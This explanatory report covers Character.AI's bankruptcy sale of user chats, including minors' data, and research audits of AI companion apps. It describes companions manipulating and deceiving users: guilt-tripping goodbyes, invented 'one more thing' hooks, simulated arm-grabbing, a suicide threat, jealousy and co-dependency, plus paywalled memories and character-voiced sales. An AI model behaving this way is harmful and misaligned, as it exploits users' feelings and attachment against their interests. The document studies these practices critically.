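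On 14 November the company named an opening bidder for everything outside Disney's licence. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before, offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. In the contract signed on 16 November, Character.AI gave assurances about user consent and age checks, but these expired once the sale closed. The buyer did not agree to any privacy or safety rules for after the sale.

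The contract also required a court order allowing the transfer of the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the order could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted. If the court required stricter privacy terms, Smirks and Pangs could presumably withdraw from the deal.

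The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their objection on 20 November. They asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder and to refuse the $350,000 fee it would collect if someone else won. They argued that any sale had to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

They also objected to the bidder's anonymity. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI had asked the court to keep its financial backer confidential because disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder only if the company named the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

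Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International. That is about $1.50 for each of the app's 21 million American accounts, and the price also covers the brand, the app and the AI models. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, will get the platform if the deal fails. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

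The court has not yet approved either sale. It has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

### Is it a sale of data?

The states' case rests mainly on what users had agreed to. The sale includes more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to registered minors. These users shared their feelings with a company that had told them in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the November terms would have let the buyer ignore that policy, refuse requests to delete data, and pass the chats on without telling users or the court.

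The company answers that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will run the platform and that the chats have to move so users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. It also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

The company's distinction is valid by Nissenbaum's standard of contextual integrity, since an app that keeps answering its users is very different from a broker that sorts them by illness. A sale without the chats would also hurt people who are attached to a character and want it to remember them.

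But the answer depends on what the new owner does. The company's announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high privacy standards, but the contract from November contains no such commitment. The terms may have improved since, as the exclusion of minors suggests. An investment firm may well want to sell the business again, and unless the court's order binds both the buyer and any later buyer, users have only a stated intention to rely on.

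Specialists have disagreed about how far the old policy would protect users. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed in October, thought a buyer would have to follow it until users agreed to a change. The attorneys general concluded that the buyer would not have to. Their reading carries more weight for this sale because they had seen the contract, which did not yet exist when Saubestre commented.

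Saubestre also argued that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. States made a similar demand after the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia did not oppose its sale to TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, partly because they saw TTAM as an affiliate and expected no data to move. They still insisted that auctioning the company to an outsider would require each customer's informed consent, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025).

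The court approved the sale of 23andMe, but the approval gives Character.AI limited support. The new owner of 23andMe had a long connection to the company, whereas Character.AI's new owner would be a company that did not exist when users wrote their messages, or even when the bankruptcy began.

Under an opt-in rule, people who miss the email could lose years of conversations. The court could reduce that risk by locking each account until its owner next logs in, then asking the owner whether to transfer or delete it. Active users would lose almost nothing, and the buyer would not obtain the private conversations of people who had forgotten about the app. The buyer would also get fewer accounts, which could lower the price and leave less money for creditors.

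### Which accounts belong to children?

The 2.1 million figure includes only accounts whose holders declared an age under 18, so it leaves out children who gave a false date of birth. In their October notice, the states also warned that the company may have recorded some minors' data as adult data.

Children have had a strong reason to lie about their age since November 2025, when Character.AI stopped letting under-18s use open-ended chat. The Kentucky Attorney General notes in a complaint that they could still use other features, such as Stories. But any child who wanted to keep talking freely to a character had to pass as an adult, so the rule protected honest children but also made the company's age records less reliable.

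Zaman and Garimella found that software can estimate age from what people write, but not very well. A message about homework could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but the company would have to collect even more sensitive data, and people who no longer use the app are unlikely to send their documents.

Wrongly holding back an adult's account does less harm than letting a child's chats go to a buyer. The adult can prove their age and get the account back, but the disclosure of the child's chats cannot be undone. This is a good reason to hold back every account whose owner's age is in doubt, even if doing so annoys some adults.

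The company's promise covers the accounts of "under-18 users", but someone who joined at 15 in 2023 is 18 now. On its face, that wording would let the account transfer with everything its owner wrote at 15. The states' objection, which Hong quotes from the filing, is broader and covers chats "created when they were minors". For users who gave their true date of birth, the company could easily fix this by comparing that date with the date of each message.

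### Can a company take chats back out of a model?

Leaving out a child's account does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Training makes tiny changes to a very large set of numbers, and each conversation's effect mixes with the effects of all the others, so there is no separate entry for one user that could be deleted. According to Jones, European data protection authorities have warned that models may retain personal data from their training and that people can sometimes recover it. The surest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one without the data, which is expensive.

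Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models before. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13. The US Federal Trade Commission gave a similar order to Everalbum, a photo app, over models built from users' biometric data. The states cite such cases and want the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. But those orders came out of settlements with a regulator, and a bankruptcy judge may be more reluctant to destroy something that creditors are counting on. Blocking the sale of a particular model would be a smaller step than destroying it.

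Character.AI may have the records to make that possible. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone examines them.

Holding back the models seems reasonable, even if the court lets the app keep running in the meantime. If good records show which chats trained each model, the court could hold back only the models that learned from children's chats. If the records are poor, nobody can show that any of the models is free of those chats. The conversations in question include those of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. His mother's lawsuit against the company was settled in October, and the public still doesn't know whether his chats helped train the models now for sale.

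## What do companions say when users try to leave, and is it manipulation?

The company that runs a companion can use what it knows about a user's feelings in the very next reply, while a buyer, a hacker or a court may obtain her chats months after she wrote them. Researchers have studied this immediate use most closely when a user says goodbye, because an app that earns money from long use then has a reason to delay her.

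### What counts as manipulation?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily discover. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion openly takes away their other options. Lying counts as manipulation because it plants a false belief. The weakness exploited may be a mental shortcut that nearly everyone uses or a fear particular to one person, and a companion's memory tends to contain such fears.

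Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website tricks that make people do things they did not mean to do, such as signing up for something. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compares 19 definitions of the term and finds no single idea common to all of them. It proposes several standards for judging a design, of which the user's welfare is the most common in the literature. By that standard, a dark pattern changes the options presented to the user so that the provider gains and the user loses money, privacy, time or attention. Because this test looks at what happens to the user, a design can fail it even if nobody meant harm.

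The two accounts disagree about some ordinary cases. Suppose the hospital worker says she is going to bed, and her companion replies that it exists only for her and cannot bear to be left. She can see that the reply is meant to keep her talking. Susser and colleagues doubt that such open guilt-tripping is successful manipulation, and suspect that it is usually an attempt at hidden influence that got noticed. Under the welfare test, it is a dark pattern if she loses sleep and the company profits. Now suppose the companion hints at a secret, and she happily stays up another hour without noticing why. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation, though they allow that a large enough benefit might justify it. Under the welfare test, there would be nothing wrong with the hint.

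They also differ over intention, which is hard to apply to chatbots. A language model writes the reply, and perhaps nobody at the company decided that it should press the user to stay. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) points out that dark patterns can arise from a model's output without any designer meaning to deceive. The paper adds that design choices still matter, because different platforms show different patterns.

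If manipulation strictly required intention, many chatbots would not count as manipulative, even though users feel the same pressure whether or not anyone intended it. A more useful definition is that a reply is emotionally manipulative if it works by exploiting a person's feelings or social habits rather than by giving reasons, whether or not the person notices. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers users towards what benefits the provider, against their own interests.

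Neither label proves that a reply changes what anyone does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues in the same journal, argues that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does. There is now some evidence about the effects of replies to goodbyes.

### How often do people say goodbye?

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all, since they could simply close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These expressions appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot (a chatbot online since 2008), 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from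 the researchers' own earlier experiment on loneliness.

The share of users who said goodbye rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the most absorbed users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a goodbye is a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", and that a company paid for engagement would be tempted to act on it.

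These figures may not hold for the biggest companion apps. Flourish is the only current commercial companion among the three sources, and it was the one that let users leave. People who talk to a Replika partner every night may say goodbye much more often, as they would to a human partner.

### What six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six apps from Google's store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded only the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times for each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time.

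Two authors read all the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, agreeing almost perfectly. The table gives an example of each tactic. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and total more than the 374 manipulative replies because some replies combined tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Replies, out of 1,000 from five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
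| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 50 |
| Ignoring the farewell | The character carries on with the conversation | 12 |

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulation, at 59% of its replies, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5%, Chai at 13.5% and Flourish at 0%.

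The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish and represents 374 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 374 of 1,200, or 31.2%. Both figures weight every app equally, regardless of how many users it has, so neither is the chance that a typical user gets one of these replies.

Both figures also depend on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic was premature exit, with replies like "leaving already?", which many hosts say even when they don't mind a guest going. Claims of being hurt and refusals to let the user leave are harder to defend, and they appeared in at most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or about 13%.

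### Why was Flourish different?

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. At the time of the audit, it was also the only one of the six that did not sell premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would not try to keep users from leaving, and they take the result as a sign that manipulative farewells are not inevitable.

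One app that is friendly and lets people leave is enough to show that a companion can do both. Even if the 200 trials missed a few cases of manipulation, the app's true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about why the other apps try to keep users from leaving. Flourish differs from them in how it is funded, but also in its character and in what people discuss with it. Rates among the other five do not closely follow their sources of income either. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate.

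### What if the user wanted drama?

The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, whose users often come for a story. When a character in a story grabs someone's arm, that is a stage direction. A possessive character who says a calm goodbye to everyone is badly written, and some users would complain.

The wording of some farewells makes this harder to judge. "I think I'll log off now" can only be about the app, but another line on the researchers' list, "It's time for me to head out", could just as well come from a character leaving a tavern. If a model interpreted it as part of the story, continuing the scene would be reasonable. The published rates do not separate the two kinds of farewell.

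In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, much depends on what the user asked for. Its list of "engagement hooks" includes cliffhangers and remarks such as "I thought you forgot about me", but also "I'm always here for you", which many people would want to hear from a companion. The test therefore has a separate instruction for users who explicitly asked for a companion. Joshi and colleagues recommend making role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, which would at least make clear what each user had agreed to.

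Role-play explains less about Replika, which presents itself as a single companion "who cares" rather than a range of characters that includes villains, so its 31% is perhaps the most informative figure in the audit. Even a user who has chosen a jealous character has agreed to jealousy only within the story, which she leaves when she says she is logging off.

The audit has other limits. GPT-4o had instructions to ask follow-up questions and keep the chat lively, so each simulated user showed great interest and then left abruptly after a few minutes at most, and some surprise at that would be natural. The researchers also recorded only the first reply to each farewell, so the audit can't show whether the apps accepted a second goodbye. And it took place before the end of May 2025. These apps change their models often, so they may behave differently now.

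### Do the replies keep people talking?

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4 to sound like a popular companion. They then saw a message that the required time was over and had to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the farewell. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

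| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 15.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 41.7 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55.1 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63.3 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 97.8 |

All five messages kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 15.7 times as many messages as the control group (3.60 vs. 0.23) and stayed about six times as long (97.8 vs. 15.9). The paper's widely quoted "14×" is smaller because it is the increase over the control group, 14.7 times, rounded down.

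The ratios look large because hardly anyone in the control group wrote anything. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds and between three and four messages, which averaged fewer than five words each.

Combining these times with the audit gives a rough estimate of how much time the tactics take from a regular user. If the five apps' replies had the same effects outside the laboratory, they would add about 15 seconds to an average goodbye. Someone who said goodbye every night would lose about an hour and a half a year. The extra time has some value to a company with millions of users, but for most people lost time is not the main reason to worry.

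The control reply probably makes the effect look larger. In it, Jessie simply said goodbye and wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which needs no answer. Most of the manipulative replies included a question or left something unsaid, and people tend to answer questions. An innocent "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept some people for half a minute. The experiment didn't test a reply like that, so it shows that the manipulative replies delay people, but not how much of the delay is due to manipulation.

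### What were people doing in the extra time?

Most people who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, all from people who had written at least once more. In 75.4% of these, the person said again that they were going. The figure does not describe all 1,161 participants, since many of the others had just pressed the button.

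About 43% of the 250 people answered politely. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough", and another offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie supposedly grabbed their arm. Others were less gentle, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" after Jessie begged them to stay.

Everyone in the sample showed curiosity after the hook, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say, compared with only 2% after the begging. It makes sense to treat the hook separately because it restarted the conversation, while the other replies mainly forced people to say goodbye twice.

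The questionnaire results were consistent with this. Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they wanted to continue for fun. The researchers then tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped account for the hook's effect on messages, words and time. After all five replies, anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which fits people sending short, sharp corrections. Guilt did not account for the extra engagement, even where the reply seemed written to produce it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago.

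Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed either. The researchers regard this as a sign of manipulation, because the company gets more of the user's time and the user gets no more pleasure. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57 with or without it. So people were not miserable while they stayed, but the hook did not keep them there by making them expect more fun.

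The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about time. The researchers assigned replies at random but could not do the same with feelings, which people rated only after the chat had ended. Someone who had just spent two minutes asking Jessie questions could easily conclude that they had been curious. In the second experiment, people who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment, which makes the two hard to separate.

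The second experiment mainly tested whether the hook's effect depends on a relationship. Half the participants talked to Jessie for 5 minutes and half for 15, and the hook was equally effective in both groups. People can be curious about an unfinished message without being lonely or attached.

### Does it cost the company anything?

Mathur and colleagues note an objection to judging designs by users' welfare: customers can punish a company that treats them badly if they leave it. A final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that this works only for some tactics. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange in which a fictional app's companion answered a goodbye, then asked whether they would stop using the app, warn others about it or want to see the company sued.

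The cruder replies made people more inclined to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to stop using it was 70.0 after the begging and 73.8 after the arm-grabbing, compared with 45.6 after a neutral reply and 43.0 after the "one more thing" hook. The hook also didn't make people significantly more inclined to warn others or to sue. It kept people longest and did the company no harm that the researchers could measure, so competition is unlikely to get rid of it.

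In August 2026, De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this kind. His own data complicate that a little, because participants in the final experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They didn't hold it against the company, though. But they were reading somebody else's conversation in a survey about it, and manipulation is probably harder to notice in one's own chat.

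Noticing the manipulation seems to help users leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk on a later version of the research, De Freitas (2026) reported that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, had read about "manipulation in goodbyes" and said that knowing about it had started to push them away from character apps. One interviewee is weak evidence, but the account is consistent with De Freitas's finding.

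### People in long relationships

All these experiments used paid volunteers who were meeting a chatbot for the first time, or only reading about one. None of them had decided to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. They also had no existing relationship with Jessie that they could lose by leaving.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* covers people the experiments miss. It draws on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that kept coaxing them to continue, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

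The study can't show how common clinging replies are. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached people who had already posted about their relationships, who may well have had more dramatic experiences than most. But the chats show that these replies occur in long relationships as well as in staged first meetings, and can be far more extreme in long relationships.

The same words probably affect users more in such a relationship. Guilt had no measurable effect on strangers, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open that it could have one after longer or more intimate conversations. Past relationships with people may matter too. After the first experiment, some participants discussed it on Reddit, and one wrote that Jessie's reply reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left. For someone with that history, a reply that delays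 the average person by 26 seconds could be very unpleasant.

Everybody in the experiment knew that Jessie was software, so the polite answers to it fit Freire and colleagues' warning that people may keep treating software as a person even when they know what it is. A single goodbye cannot show whether months of such replies make people dependent.

Still, a warm goodbye that accepts the user's decision is probably kinder than a curt one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. After saying goodbye to a version that avoided relationships, 15.8% of people felt worse, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The example of Flourish suggests that companions can be built to say goodbye warmly and still let the user go.

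### Which of these replies are manipulative?

"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" has the strongest claim to being called manipulation, although it sounds the most harmless. A language model composes its next message only after the user answers, so it normally has nothing more to say when it produces the hook. The same goes for a companion that offers to show a selfie it took that day. The user is left with a false belief, and Susser and colleagues count deception as a form of manipulation. The hook is also less effective when people suspect its purpose, as one would expect of an influence that depends on being hidden.

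Begging, by contrast, has an obvious purpose, so it mostly doesn't count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. It is still emotional manipulation in the wider sense, because it relies on pity and good manners and gives the user no good reason to stay. More than half of the people who kept writing after Jessie begged did so out of politeness. The harm depends on who receives the message. Begging is a minor annoyance to a stranger, but a suicide threat to someone who loves the companion is cruel, even when made openly.

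"You're leaving already?" is a weak example of manipulation. Said once, it is ordinary politeness, and it would be odd to forbid companions from using such a common phrase. It becomes a dark pattern if the app keeps saying it after the user has repeated that she is going.

The mix of tactics in the audit does not look as if companies planned it carefully. A company that had tested its farewells would use the hook constantly and drop the replies in which the character grabs the user's arm, since those make people want to quit, yet the two appeared almost equally often. Many of these replies probably come from the characters' descriptions and from the fiction and conversation that the models learned from, and the companies probably had little reason to look for them. Ignorance was a better excuse before the research appeared. A company can now run the same audit on its own app in an afternoon,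 and if it finds the same replies and leaves them in place, it is keeping them deliberately.

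## How do companion apps turn attachment into time and money?

Points systems and virtual shops are better evidence of a company's aims than clingy goodbyes are. Somebody has to design the points system, stock the shop and set its prices, whereas a language model can produce a clingy goodbye without anyone having planned it.

Rauh and colleagues, a team led from Trinity College Dublin, examined such features in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started with a list of more than 130 companion apps, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their character, and picked the five with the most users.

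### The Dublin audit

One researcher tested each app in three stages on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The researcher first signed up and created a character, then explored everything available without paying, including settings, shops and mini-games, and sent the character a few messages. In the third stage, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

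The whole team annotated the first recordings. For the second and third stages, two researchers separately recorded every problem they saw in each app, then met to compare notes. They judged dark patterns by their effect on users' welfare, regardless of the designer's intent.

| App | Problems in how information was given | Problems in how choices were presented | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphism | Stereotypes and erotica |
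|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 33 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 | 55 |

Most of the 87 information problems were missing or unclear facts, such as how many images a subscriber could generate. Just over half of the 100 choice problems involved presenting options unequally, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a small X.

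The first three columns add up to 276 dark patterns, with between 50 and 63 in each app. These totals are a poor way to rank the apps, because a small X counts as much as a slot machine, and an app with more screens has more places for dark patterns to appear. The apps differ much more in anthropomorphism. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 84 were in text or images from the AI models, but 67 were in the interface, which people designed.

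### Levels, coins and daily rewards

Replika, Linky and Paradot each assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. The level rises with use and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot users earn "relationship points". According to Replika's help page *What is XP and how does it work?*, users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit, and the companion will know them noticeably better by level 30.

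That is partly true, since a companion with more conversations to draw on can remember more. But the level measures how much a user has chatted, not how close they are to the companion. Someone could confide everything important in one evening and stay near the bottom, or reach level 50 through small talk.

The same page tells users, "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!" eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says the companion's mood also depends on how many gifts or coins the user gives it. A user who believes the page may feel she is making her companion unhappy by spending a weekend with friends, even if it never complains.

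All five apps have their own currency. Replika has two, coins and gems, and users can buy gems and convert them into coins. They can spend either on clothes, furniture or changes to the companion's personality, as Replika explains on another help page. Virtual money makes it harder to see what a jacket costs in real money, and it can leave users with a balance too small to spend unless they buy more. Linky lets users spend its currency on randomly drawn cards of varying rarity, which Rauh and colleagues class as gambling.

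Replika, Linky and Paradot also give users currency the first time they open the app each day. Replika gives users a surprise from the shop on the seventh day in a row, then restarts the count. Linky puts the daily reward on its subscription screen, so users who collect it are likely to see the subscription offers.

Linky and Paradot pay users in currency to turn on notifications. Linky then sends dozens a day, most of them suggestive. A user can accept Linky's offer in a moment, but has to change at least four settings on two screens to stop the notifications.

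These features are also common outside the five apps. Brigham and colleagues found levels in 12 of the 30 apps they tried. Six apps gave users in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, one of those three, gave one gem for every five minutes. PolyBuzz heavily discounted its currency for users who linked a credit card, and a linked card also makes the next purchase easier.

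### Paying for the relationship itself

The apps also sell things closer to the relationship than clothes or furniture. Paradot notified the researcher that it was creating memories, but tapping to view them led to an offer to upgrade, even though the user supplies the facts they contain. If the hospital worker wanted to check what such an app had recorded about Dan, she might have to pay. Charging for access makes money from her curiosity and makes mistakes in the record harder to notice.

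Replika's diary is free to read, but it can still benefit the company. Rauh and colleagues found entries that seemed to steer users towards certain topics and encourage them to disclose more. Replika has also announced "Quests", which give users coins, gems and gifts for activities that include exploring diaries. The app can therefore reward users for reading invented entries that encourage them to share personal information.

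Companion apps can also charge for a change in relationship status. In an older reply to a customer on *Replika*'s App Store page, the developer explained that it had moved romantic role-play to the paid version because romance was "part of a change in relationship 'status'". Someone who had grown fond of a free companion would have to subscribe to change its status to partner.

Some apps use the character to sell. Replika shows the companion behind its subscription offers, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. EVA AI presents advertisements for its premium version as if the companion had written them. This differs from ordinary selling because users may buy out of love for the character.

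Paid features do not always match their advertising. Paradot describes its paid companion as "smarter, more emotionally aware", and some apps claim "infinite" memory. Rauh and colleagues found that generated pictures looked worse than the samples. Reviewers on Google's store complained that characters forgot basic facts, which is a worse fault in a companion app than in other software because people are paying for a companion that knows them.

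### What happens when a customer cancels

The audit also tested a more final farewell than the goodnights De Freitas and colleagues studied. The researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's asked what was making the researcher want to cancel "our chats", and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character tried to make the researcher feel a little guilty and then walked away. Paradot sent no text, only a picture of its character with a blank expression.

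One reply from each app cannot show how the apps usually respond, but an appeal at this point could lead the user to pay for another month rather than just chat for another minute. Rauh and colleagues also found the instructions for unsubscribing unclear for every app except Nomi, whose character made the most emotional appeal.

Brigham and colleagues found similar appeals in the interface. When they deleted a Replika account, a screen showed the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" Two smaller apps responded to an attempt to leave a chat with a message, written as if by the companion, suggesting that leaving would be "cruel".

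### Whose bodies and desires the apps assume

In Paradot's customisation shop, every white skin tone cost more than any non-white one. The company may have meant to charge more for popular options, or may never have thought about it. Either way, users learn from the prices that white skin is a luxury. Paradot also offered few or no body types outside conventional beauty standards, and Linky described one skin colour as "yellow".

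Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content, mostly involving women. Its opening screen included characters with incest themes, and a "Yandere" category offered possessive and violent partners. The researcher had signed up as a man who wanted to talk to women, so other users might see something different, but sexual content began to appear before the researcher chose a preference. Some adults want such content, but putting it on the first screen and in notifications also shows it to people who came for the friendship these apps advertise.

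### What the terms allow

The characters are affectionate, but all five companies' terms implied that users alone were responsible for their own safety and for what the model produced. Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky said they could change their terms immediately and without notice.

Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use personal data for "any purpose". HiWaifu did not say clearly whether it shared messages with outside companies, and Paradot did not clearly explain how users could control tracking. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026), by the same Dublin team, adds that Replika treats training its AI as necessary to provide the service, which implies that users cannot refuse.

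Attachment makes such terms harder to resist. Someone who dislikes a music service's new terms can find the same songs elsewhere, but she cannot easily move a companion and two years of shared history to a competitor. Many users were distressed when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Rauh and colleagues note that this distress shows how much leverage a company gains over people who have become attached to its product.

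### How much weight the audit can bear

The recordings cover only a new user's first day or two, so they cannot show what happens at level 40 or after a year of shared memories, when an appeal to stay might be much more effective. They also date from November 2025, and the apps change often.

Many entries are judgement calls about ordinary marketing. After comparing notes, the annotators still disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns. Disagreement was most common, at 12%, among the 89 "other" patterns, which include many of the features particular to companions. Examples include locking features behind levels, paying users to invite friends, and having a character thank users after a purchase. Even where the annotators agreed closely, people outside the team might classify the patterns differently.

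The policy brief acknowledges that it is hard to confirm how effectively the features manipulate people, but it treats their presence as enough evidence that designers meant to increase spending, engagement and disclosure. That inference is convincing for a daily reward, which has little other purpose, but less so for a diary, which a designer might add because users enjoy reading it.

### What long relationships add

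*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, by Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington, covers the later stages that the audit missed. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults for about an hour each, then asked them for screenshots matching 13 prompts on a board, such as a bedtime conversation or a task done together. Thirteen took part in this diary stage. Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship, and several had fallen in love with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

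Chen and Hiniker sort the companions' behaviour into three groups. The first, "manufacturing intimacy", covers rushing the relationship forward, agreeing with the user and claiming to share her world. One woman's romance with Claude began after it wrote an essay for her and added thanks to "my human partner". Another was travelling alone when her companion recommended a nearby restaurant, saying he had eaten there on a business trip. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, though she knew the trip was invented.

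"Fostering co-dependency" means making users feel that they need the companion and that it needs them. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately began asking what was worrying it. Other companions ended almost every message with a question, or told users that their families didn't understand them as well as the companion did.

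The last group, "violating relational boundaries", includes jealousy, unwanted sexual remarks and manufactured quarrels. One woman told her companion that she disliked how he turned every topic to sex, but he said it was part of his nature. Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

Some of this behaviour came from characters that users had created. One user based the companion that threatened suicide on a character with a mental illness in a book. The woman who dated the companion did not know the book, and he seemed a gentleman at first. The platform still chose to offer such a character without adequate safeguards, but the threat is poor evidence that anyone designed it to retain customers.

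Sixteen people can describe how this behaviour feels in a relationship, but their accounts cannot show whether quarrels are more common in apps that charge by the message. We would want to know that before blaming the business model. Participants also chose which screenshots to share, and the prompts asked for key moments, so uneventful conversations are probably under-represented. Not all the accounts were unhappy. One man whose companion claimed to share his experience of autism said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40.

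### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Drawing on these accounts, Chen and Hiniker define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships to make them act in the product's interests instead of their own. Older dark patterns mostly exploit mental shortcuts. A countdown timer, for example, works because people overvalue what is about to run out. A companion's quarrel exploits people's desire to make up with someone they care about, which is usually a good impulse.

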